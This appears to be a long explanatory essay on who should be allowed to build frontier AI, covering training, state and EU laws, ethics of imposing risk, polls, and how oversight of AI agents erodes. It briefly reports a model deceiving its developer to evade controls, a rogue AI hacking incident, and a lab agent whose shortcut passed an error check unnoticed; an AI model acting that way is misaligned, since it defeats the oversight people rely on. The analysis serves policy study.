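# Who should be permitted to build powerful AI, and whether profit leads developers to discard human judgment

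## How powerful AI is built, by whom, and under what rules

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in most countries they do not need permission to do so. Whether this should continue is a matter of political debate. One argument for change is that commercial pressure will lead companies to remove human judgment from decisions that affect everyone, because people are slow and cost money. The strength of this argument depends partly on what a company does between buying computer chips and selling a product, and on when someone outside the company could tell it to stop.

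Researchers and legislators use the term "frontier model" for a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. General-purpose means that a single model can draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a chemical reaction. The standard rises as models improve, and the frontier models of 2023 would look weak today. The developer is the organization that trains the model and decides whether to use or release it.

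### From training to release

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input such as a question becomes an output such as an answer. The weights start out random. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and on tasks where a scoring system rewards success (reinforcement learning). Because nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

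Testers check, for instance, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or can break into computers without a person directing it. Much of this work happens inside the company, but some outsiders also take part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. These agreements let the center test models but don't give it the power to block their release.

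Employees usually get a new model before customers do. A developer's use of a model for its own work, called internal use, can include writing software, running experiments and helping to build the next model. It can happen before a public release or without one. A model at this stage may already have access to important systems, while the public may not know it exists.

Developers release models in one of two ways. Most often, the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the model, on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for misuse, cut off a user, and quickly change or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run, study or change the model, including training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can recall the weights once other people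 have copied them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025.

In practice, these stages overlap. Developers test partly trained versions, staff start using a model while testing continues, and released models go back for more training. An outsider could still intervene at recognizable points.

The earliest point at which an outsider could intervene is the supply of computing power, because developers can't train a model without buying chips or renting them from a data center. The next is just before training starts, when the outsider would have to decide without knowing what the model will be able to do. A decision made before extensive internal use, or before release, could be based on test results. After release, an order to withdraw the model works if users reach it through the developer's servers, but is close to useless if the weights are open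 for anyone to download.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a full shutdown capability in place before they began initial training, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to know who their customers were. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, an understandable objection because developers can't shut down copies running on other people's machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the law that California passed a year later left those duties out.

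### Who builds frontier models, and what it costs

In late 2026 the developers at or near the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to CSIS, only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and fundraising capability to keep going. Open weights let many thousands of people run and modify a strong model, but they don't enable those people to train the next one from scratch. An authority that licensed frontier training would therefore have perhaps a dozen applicants, while one that tried to control every modified copy would have to oversee many thousands of people.

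Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, and the public figures are rough. A critic of state regulation, writing in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, called training two frontier models "a billion dollar undertaking" and said that one run may last several months. The critic used this round number to argue that no company can afford a separate model for each state, but the order of magnitude is plausible. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS points out that the full computing cost seems to have been much higher, because hundreds of experiments came before the final run. Other quoted prices may also leave out such earlier work, so they need the same check.

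### Measuring a model by its training

Lawmakers need a way to tell a frontier model from an ordinary one, preferably before it is built. Most laws use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring compute to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the main European threshold of 10^25.

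A rule of thumb gives the compute of the first, text-predicting phase:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its guess, and the algorithm needs about four more to work out how each weight should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

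6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model's training compute was more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, its developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the American total, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

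If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are reasonable round figures for the chips of 2024, the example takes 25 million chip-hours and costs $50 million. A model trained with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must have technical documentation and a copyright policy. From 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European AI Office can designate a smaller model for the upper tier. None of these duties requires developers to get permission first. The Act's wording is broad, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice.

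The number of models above each threshold is uncertain because outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute. CSIS, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Taken literally, this count would put only two developers under the American state laws. It is already old for this field, and it can include only models whose training compute someone has been able to estimate.

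A deeper worry about using compute as a test is that better methods can put dangerous abilities into cheaper models, which Newsom gave as a reason for his veto. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large companies at the frontier instead of picking out models by their technical features, much as financial regulators supervise a bank rather than each loan. The state laws combine the two approaches by defining a frontier model by compute and reserving their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train an enormous model and have only the lighter duties.

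### What the law asks of developers

No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before it trains a frontier model, uses it internally or releases it. Proposals before Congress would change this, but none is law yet. When the federal government moved to hold back particular models in June 2026, it relied on other means. The standing rules come from three states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that a presidential order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states over AI laws, but did not stop these three.

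California's SB 53 came first, and it is the only one of the three in force at the end of 2026. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

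When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments. It may publish the report on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand. A model that stays inside the company doesn't require this report. For internal use, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, by default every three months.

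The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this wording. The main differences are the dates, the deadlines and a yearly outside audit that only Illinois requires. The New York dates below come from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives California's penalty.

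| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

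All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The penalties are small relative to the companies' size. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind California's version. Writing rules too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. So the state lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that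 changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

A state may fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but these laws set no minimum for what the framework must achieve, so a company can fully comply with a weak one. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires safety practices that are adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of the three states but a less accurate one of the EU, where developers have a loosely worded duty to mitigate risks.

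The incident rules are narrow as well. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the states define, two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, called that a mistake.

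No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The requirement differs from a license because neither statute makes the filing depend on whether the model is safe or the company is fit to build it.

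## Grounds for allowing someone to build a risky technology

Laws control other dangerous activities in two ways. Under a permission system, an authority checks the person or the product beforehand, as with airline pilots and new medicines. Under a liability system, anyone may go ahead, and a court makes them pay if they hurt someone. Most countries combine the two for cars, requiring drivers to have a license and to pay for damage they cause in a crash.

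American courts often judge care by the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. As Perry (2023) explains, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost them less than the expected loss it would have spared someone else:

negligent if B < P × L

A developer is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the size of the possible loss (L) multiplied by how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss (P). For example, a $1 million test that would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5 billion in damage is worth $5 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

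*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) compares an AI developer that doesn't test its systems to a driver who has never had the brakes checked. The comparison supports a duty to test before release, but it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable after testing, and the paper offers no general rule for that. A court would also have trouble estimating P, the probability of harm, because there is no long record of accidents with frontier models.

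Under liability, nobody needs to predict what a technology will do, because courts judge harm after it has happened. But liability works badly for some kinds of harm. If a company worth $50 billion causes $5 trillion in damage, its victims can recover at most 1% of their losses, and the company had little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay. If someone designs a disease with the help of one of several freely downloadable models, the victims may never find out which model it was or who used it. Some harm is also irreversible. Compensation can't undo deaths, and after a large enough catastrophe there would be no courts to award it.

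These arguments support requiring permission first only where such harms are a serious possibility. Most harm from AI, such as a botched tax return, is small enough to pay for and easy to trace. For the most dangerous systems, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would require developers to give extensive safety guarantees before building them, and would also hold developers strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even if they were careful.

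### Four arguments about who may build

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularized the term "permissionless innovation" for the view that people should be free to try new technologies by default. The argument is that people may do as they like unless someone makes a good case that it will seriously harm others, and that nobody can foresee most of the effects of a new technology. Society can correct the harms as they appear, but when a regulator blocks an invention, hardly anyone notices the lost benefits because they never appear. On this view, a developer therefore shouldn't need permission.

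Harm is a weak basis for deciding which risks to allow. Suppose two people drive home equally carefully, and one of them hits a child. Their conduct was the same until that moment, so a test based on harm can't separate them in advance. Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that such a test can't be used to distinguish good from bad risks to others, because it conflates how conduct looks beforehand with how it looks afterwards. A duty of care works better because it concerns what the driver did before the accident.

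Defenders of permissionless innovation can restate it as a liberty to build unless someone shows that the risk is unreasonable. This version is better, but objectors can't show that before a frontier model is built, because most of the evidence about what a model can do comes from training and testing it. Thierer also accepts exceptions for catastrophic and irreversible harm when the case for an exception is strong. The dispute about frontier models is largely about whether they fall under that exception, so the liberty argument can't settle it.

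A second argument is that it is wrong to put people at serious risk without their consent. A frontier model might put nearly everyone at serious risk, so its developer needs nearly everyone's consent. Only a company's customers and investors have agreed to anything. Aguirre takes this view, arguing that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build AI systems that are smarter than people and act on their own.

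If everyone must consent, however, nothing risky can ever happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that each resident of a town could then veto anyone else's driving there. The natural reply is that people can consent collectively, through elections and legislatures. That makes the argument workable but much weaker, because people who lose a vote haven't agreed to the result, and a vote in one country can't represent people in another.

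Airline passengers rely on an examiner, rather than a vote, to decide who is fit to fly the plane. According to the competence argument, permission to build AI should likewise go to those who demonstrate the necessary skill, because some activities are acceptably safe only in skilled hands and an examiner can tell who has that skill. This is harder to judge for AI than for flying, where examiners can draw on a century of experience with aircraft, because nobody has experience controlling a system that outperforms its makers at everything. Most of the people who know the subject best also work for the companies that would be examined.

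Still, parts of the skill are testable now. An examiner can check whether a developer protects its weights from thieves, finds dangerous abilities before customers do, and can quickly shut a model down. If no developer can show that it could control a more powerful system, the argument implies that nobody should build that system yet, and its supporters can accept this. A more serious problem is that a developer's skill doesn't show whether its project is worth the risk, since a brilliant engineer might safely build something that most people don't want.

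The accountability argument holds that people with great power over others should answer to someone who can question, overrule and remove them. The head of a frontier developer has such power but answers mainly to shareholders and customers, and most of the people affected are neither. On this view, a developer should need permission from a public authority that can revoke it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives this some support. For most of the 24 risks it covered, the experts assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that are supposed to oversee them.

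Critics reply that the authority may be worse than the company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a news report from September 2026 in which President Donald Trump said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Accountability wouldn't be worth much if it depended only on one official's judgment. But its defenders also have in mind courts, legislatures and published reasons, and they can add that voters can replace a bad government but not a company's board. That is a good answer as long as the authority can act in time, since voting a government out does not undo an irreversible mistake.

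### Why people may drive without asking everyone

Driving puts strangers at risk without their consent, yet almost nobody thinks it is wrong. It is hard to explain why this risk is acceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. A simple cutoff seems arbitrary. Stealing a penny violates a person's rights just as stealing a car does, so people who take rights this seriously have no obvious reason to ignore a risk because it is tiny.

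The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, starts from the other end in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but other considerations can override it. He then looks for the conditions under which one person may put another at risk, trying five rules in turn:

1. *The total benefits outweigh the total risks.* This would let some people endanger others purely for their own gain.
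2. *The person at risk gains more than she risks.* This would stop all traffic, because a stranger's car trip is of no use to her.
3. *She gains more than she risks from a system in which several people run the same risk.* This permits driving: you may endanger me because I may endanger you. But it doesn't cover people who live near one factory and buy the products of another, and so trade different risks and benefits.
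4. *The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* This covers the factories. It also permits a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off for it.
5. *The system works to her advantage and is also equitable.* Hansson settles on this rule, as a preliminary proposal.

A frontier developer could try to meet the fifth rule by pointing to benefits such as new medicines or cheap legal advice, since the rule allows trades of unlike things. It can't appeal to the simple exchange of risks between drivers, because hardly anyone it puts at risk will ever train a frontier model in return. Whether trading benefits for risk is fair would depend on who gets the benefits. A farmer without internet access might get very little from AI but would be as exposed to a catastrophe as anyone else.

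Driving also differs from a catastrophe in whether anyone is left to deal with the harm, which doesn't show up in any one person's odds. Road traffic kills roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or about 1 in 7,000. A technology with a 1 in 7,000 chance each year of killing everyone would pose the same risk to each person and cause the same number of deaths on average. But after a car crash, other people can look after the injured, compensate the family and redesign the junction, while the catastrophe would leave nobody to do any of this. Hansson's rule relies on a continuing system of give and take, so it is hard to see how it could justify a risk of ending that system.

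Philosophers often treat compensation as a necessary part of the case for allowing risky activities, as Endörfer (2025) notes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Drivers, for example, carry insurance to compensate people they injure. If this is part of the reason people may drive, then a developer that could never pay for the worst harm it might cause lacks part of the justification that drivers have.

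The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a different test. An action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on their own behalf. Scanlon held that useful activities such as flying are permissible if people take reasonable precautions, even though the victim of a plane crash has a strong objection. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes a long dispute over whether people should make their objections before or after they know the outcome.

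Suikkanen uses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a million children will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyzes one leg of each child. The other leaves most children perfectly well but gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. Beforehand, each child has good reason to prefer the riskier vaccine. Afterwards, the children who died have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg would have had, which favors the first vaccine. Most people would choose the riskier one. But counting only objections made beforehand would also allow painful medical experiments on a few unwilling people picked at random, because everyone could expect to benefit on average. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks that they live under.

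Whether we judge complaints before or after the outcome is known matters even more for a small chance of catastrophe. Beforehand, many people might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death in return for cures for most diseases, and someone with terminal cancer might accept a much larger risk. Afterwards, every victim would have the strongest possible complaint. Scanlon's method also doesn't add complaints together, so if we judge them beforehand, it makes no difference whether the deaths would come one at a time or all at once. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* accepts something like this, arguing that on Scanlon's view donors should put malaria prevention ahead of reducing the risk of human extinction, partly because any particular future person is so unlikely ever to exist. A commenter on the forum version replied by imagining two missiles, one certain to kill a man called Bob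 and the other certain to kill 1,000 unknown people in large cities. If only each person's own odds count, we should save Bob rather than the 1,000, which seems absurd.

The driving comparison therefore works for ordinary harm from AI, but it needs a further argument to cover catastrophe. It also assumes that the risk is small. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated that, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the chance of a catastrophic outcome would be above 5 percent for all 24 risks and above 10 percent for five of them. Under many risk-management frameworks, according to the study, a 10 percent chance over five years would be intolerable. The estimates are judgments, which the study says biases may have inflated, and they matched those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. But even if the true chance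 were 1 percent rather than 10, it would be far greater than the risks that drivers impose on strangers.

### Three possible builders

The four arguments disagree about who should be allowed to build, as three imaginary cases show.

| | Careful company with no public mandate | Elected government with little expertise | Lone researcher with cheap computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Yes, unless someone shows the danger | Doesn't apply: a government needs legal authority | Yes, as for the company |
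| Consent | From customers and investors | From its own voters, in a general way | From nobody |
| Competence | As good as anyone's | Poor, unless it hires experts | Unknown |
| Accountability | Limited | Good on paper, worse if the project is secret | Mostly after the fact |

The company is the hardest case because it might well build the safest model of the three. Its competence is a reason to let it go ahead, but it also needs the consent of the people it would put at risk, just as a surgeon with excellent results still needs the patient's agreement. Also, nobody outside the company can make sure it stays careful under a new chief executive.

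The government's main weakness is easier to fix, since it can hire engineers. But its mandate is weaker than it looks, because a government elected on taxes, schools and other issues can't assume that its voters agreed to a frontier AI project.

The liberty argument supports the lone researcher as strongly as the company, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. Suppose 100 researchers each run an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call their own risk small, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. None of them could pay for the damage. A permission rule might not stop them, because they could start from open weights and modify them on hardware that no authority monitors.

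### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some campaigners would combine two of these arguments. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures.

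The demand for scientific consensus is a version of the competence argument, applied to the whole field instead of one company. Public buy-in is a version of consent. The prohibition would stay in place until both conditions were met. The text doesn't specify how broad the consensus or how strong the support must be. It also doesn't specify who would decide that the conditions had been met, and without that the prohibition could never end in an orderly way.

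Even signatories of the call for a prohibition disagree about whether it is a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The practical difference depends on how soon anyone could meet the proposal's conditions.

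### What the polls show

Alongside the statement, FLI published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent were "not bought in" on superhuman AI. Of all respondents, 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34 percent would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16 percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible, which makes it hard to defend the claim by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence.

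Polls from 2026 also show that people want control over AI, but the details depend heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to the statement's first condition.

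| Choice offered | Preferred option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

Supporters and opponents of a ban could both cite the survey accurately, because 63 percent of voters chose a ban in one forced choice and only 21 percent did in another. The most reasonable reading is that voters want binding rules and will take a ban if the only alternative is no rules. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That question offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements, so it is weaker evidence than the forced choices.

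People also want humans involved in particular decisions. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March about medical scans read by an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a person, 81 percent preferred a combination of AI and a human, and 3 percent would rely on the AI alone.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the public has already accepted the way companies develop AI. But poll results can't substitute for consent, whether they show support or opposition. A patient who consents to an operation knows what it involves and could stop it by refusing. Someone answering a poll may have just learned about superintelligence from the pollster's description, and saying no doesn't stop its development. Their answers may also be inconsistent. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the three most popular approaches were heavily regulated development, regulation like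 that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software, although new drugs need approval before sale and most software doesn't.

Among people who scored highest on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the public's caution as ignorance. But all three surveys covered only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population.

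## What human judgment is, and the argument that profit removes it

In the Quinnipiac survey, most Americans wanted a person involved in reading medical scans even when an AI tool was more accurate. The survey didn't specify what that person should do. A hospital could involve a human in every decision by having a doctor click "approve" on 400 scans an hour, but few patients would feel that this was the involvement they had asked for.

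A decision rests on human judgment when the person who makes it meets four conditions:

- They understand the matter well enough to recognize a bad answer.
- They have time to weigh it.
- They can say no, and the refusal takes effect.
- They answer for the result, meaning that others can demand reasons from them and impose consequences.

A doctor who has nine seconds per scan has too little time to judge it, even with a perfect understanding of scans and full authority to object. A researcher who sees a danger clearly may have no power to stop a launch. The worst arrangement is probably one in which a person takes the blame for failures without the understanding, time or authority to prevent them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

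European law already makes part of this distinction. The EU's data protection regulation restricts when a machine alone can make significant decisions about people. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that a company can't get around the rule with a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data.

### Four places where a developer can lose it

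Executives usually have test results when they decide whether to release a model. If the results arrive the evening before an announced launch, the executives can still say no, but they don't have time to find out whether they should. If an AI system summarized the results and nobody checked the summary against them, the executives may not understand what they are approving, even if they have plenty of time.

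During training and testing, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* an economic shift toward having AI systems supply this feedback. People still write the instructions for these AI judges, but they may never see most of the verdicts.

AI systems also do a growing share of the research inside the labs, and a researcher who reads only the results can miss how the system got them. Passi and Singh followed a biology lab that was testing AI agents, systems that carry out many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent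 the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted error and passed. A less typical fly would have led to a wrong answer that looked just as plausible. The scientists found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps.

Products that act for users leave much of the judging to them. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", but that promise is hard to keep. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities. A user who wanted to check their work would need about half an hour just to read the messages.

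### A reviewer who approves everything

Suppose a programmer supervises an agent that asks permission before each step, and the programmer has approved its last 1,000 requests. The requests may all have been fine, so this record alone doesn't prove a lack of judgment. The employer can test for judgment by planting known errors among the requests, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A programmer who catches only 2 of 20 planted errors is present but isn't exercising judgment. Catching all 20 is good evidence of attention, although someone who misses one error in seven on average would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

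Mitchell and colleagues make the larger claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The agent produces more than a person can follow, and most of it is correct, so the person starts approving requests without reading them closely ("approval fatigue"). The agent also does the work that used to keep the person in practice, so experienced people lose skill and beginners may never learn enough to spot a mistake.

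The damage could then spread to the models. If a developer treats a user's approval as a sign of success and trains on it, training will favor whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developer wants well-checked work but measures approval instead.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they rely on other people's studies, which vary in strength. Research on pilots has the longest history. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55 percent when the pilots could have checked the information themselves. The newer evidence on AI includes programmers' own accounts of boredom and a study that measured the brain activity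 of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is quite a different task from supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility rather than something anyone has observed at a developer.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions already under way. Aviation suggests that people can adapt, but not without effort, since pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot to keep their skills.

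The paper proposes similar remedies. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task without AI. Nobody would give an approval they benefit from. These measures are sensible, but nearly all of them take up paid working time, and the paper acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

### An AI checker that outperforms people

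If an AI system catches more errors than any human reviewer, adding a person to review its work could make the results worse, or at least no better. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI tool that was better than about three quarters of them. Radiologists who had the tool did about as well, on average, as those who didn't. Those who had it gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though they and the tool had looked at much the same information.

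In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

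Defenders of expert judgment can appeal to one of Meehl's own examples. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. However, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than if they had always followed it.

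Rare failures are a better reason for keeping people involved, because accuracy doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 faulty actions, of which human checkers miss 50 and an AI checker misses 10. If each miss costs $1,000, the AI checker saves $40,000. But suppose one of the 10 actions it misses deletes a hospital's records, at a cost of $5 million, and any nurse would have noticed. The AI checker's misses then cost over $5 million, compared with $50,000 for the human checkers'.

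This shows that a good average record is weak evidence about unusual cases, but it doesn't prove that people are good at rare failures. They have little experience of them either, and a bored reviewer may miss the deleted records too. A sensible arrangement might have the AI system check everything while people concentrate on the few actions that could do serious harm. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, similarly suggests automating the decisions about which the AI is confident and sending the harder ones to people.

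Meehl's finding also depends on having a record to learn from. The philosopher James Moor distinguished decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). Betting on a horse has a clear standard because the horse either wins or doesn't, so a successful gambler doesn't need to explain the choice. Choosing a career has fuzzy standards, so we have to look at the reasons as well as the results. Catching coding errors is mostly like betting on horses. Deciding whether to release an unprecedented model is more like choosing a career, because there are few past cases and people disagree about what would count as success. That leaves little evidence on which to base a formula, and someone would still have to choose the formula and answer for its results.

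### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can help a car interpret an unusual situation, but the car drives itself. If human judgment required a person to judge each decision separately, Waymo would clearly have removed it from driving.

Yet Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, so by this estimate, insisting on human drivers for the sake of human judgment would have meant 841 more injury crashes. The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes that nobody reports to the police, but crashes in which an airbag opened were also down by 82 percent, with no such adjustment. Waymo did these calculations itself, using public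 data that others can check. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reached a similar overall conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

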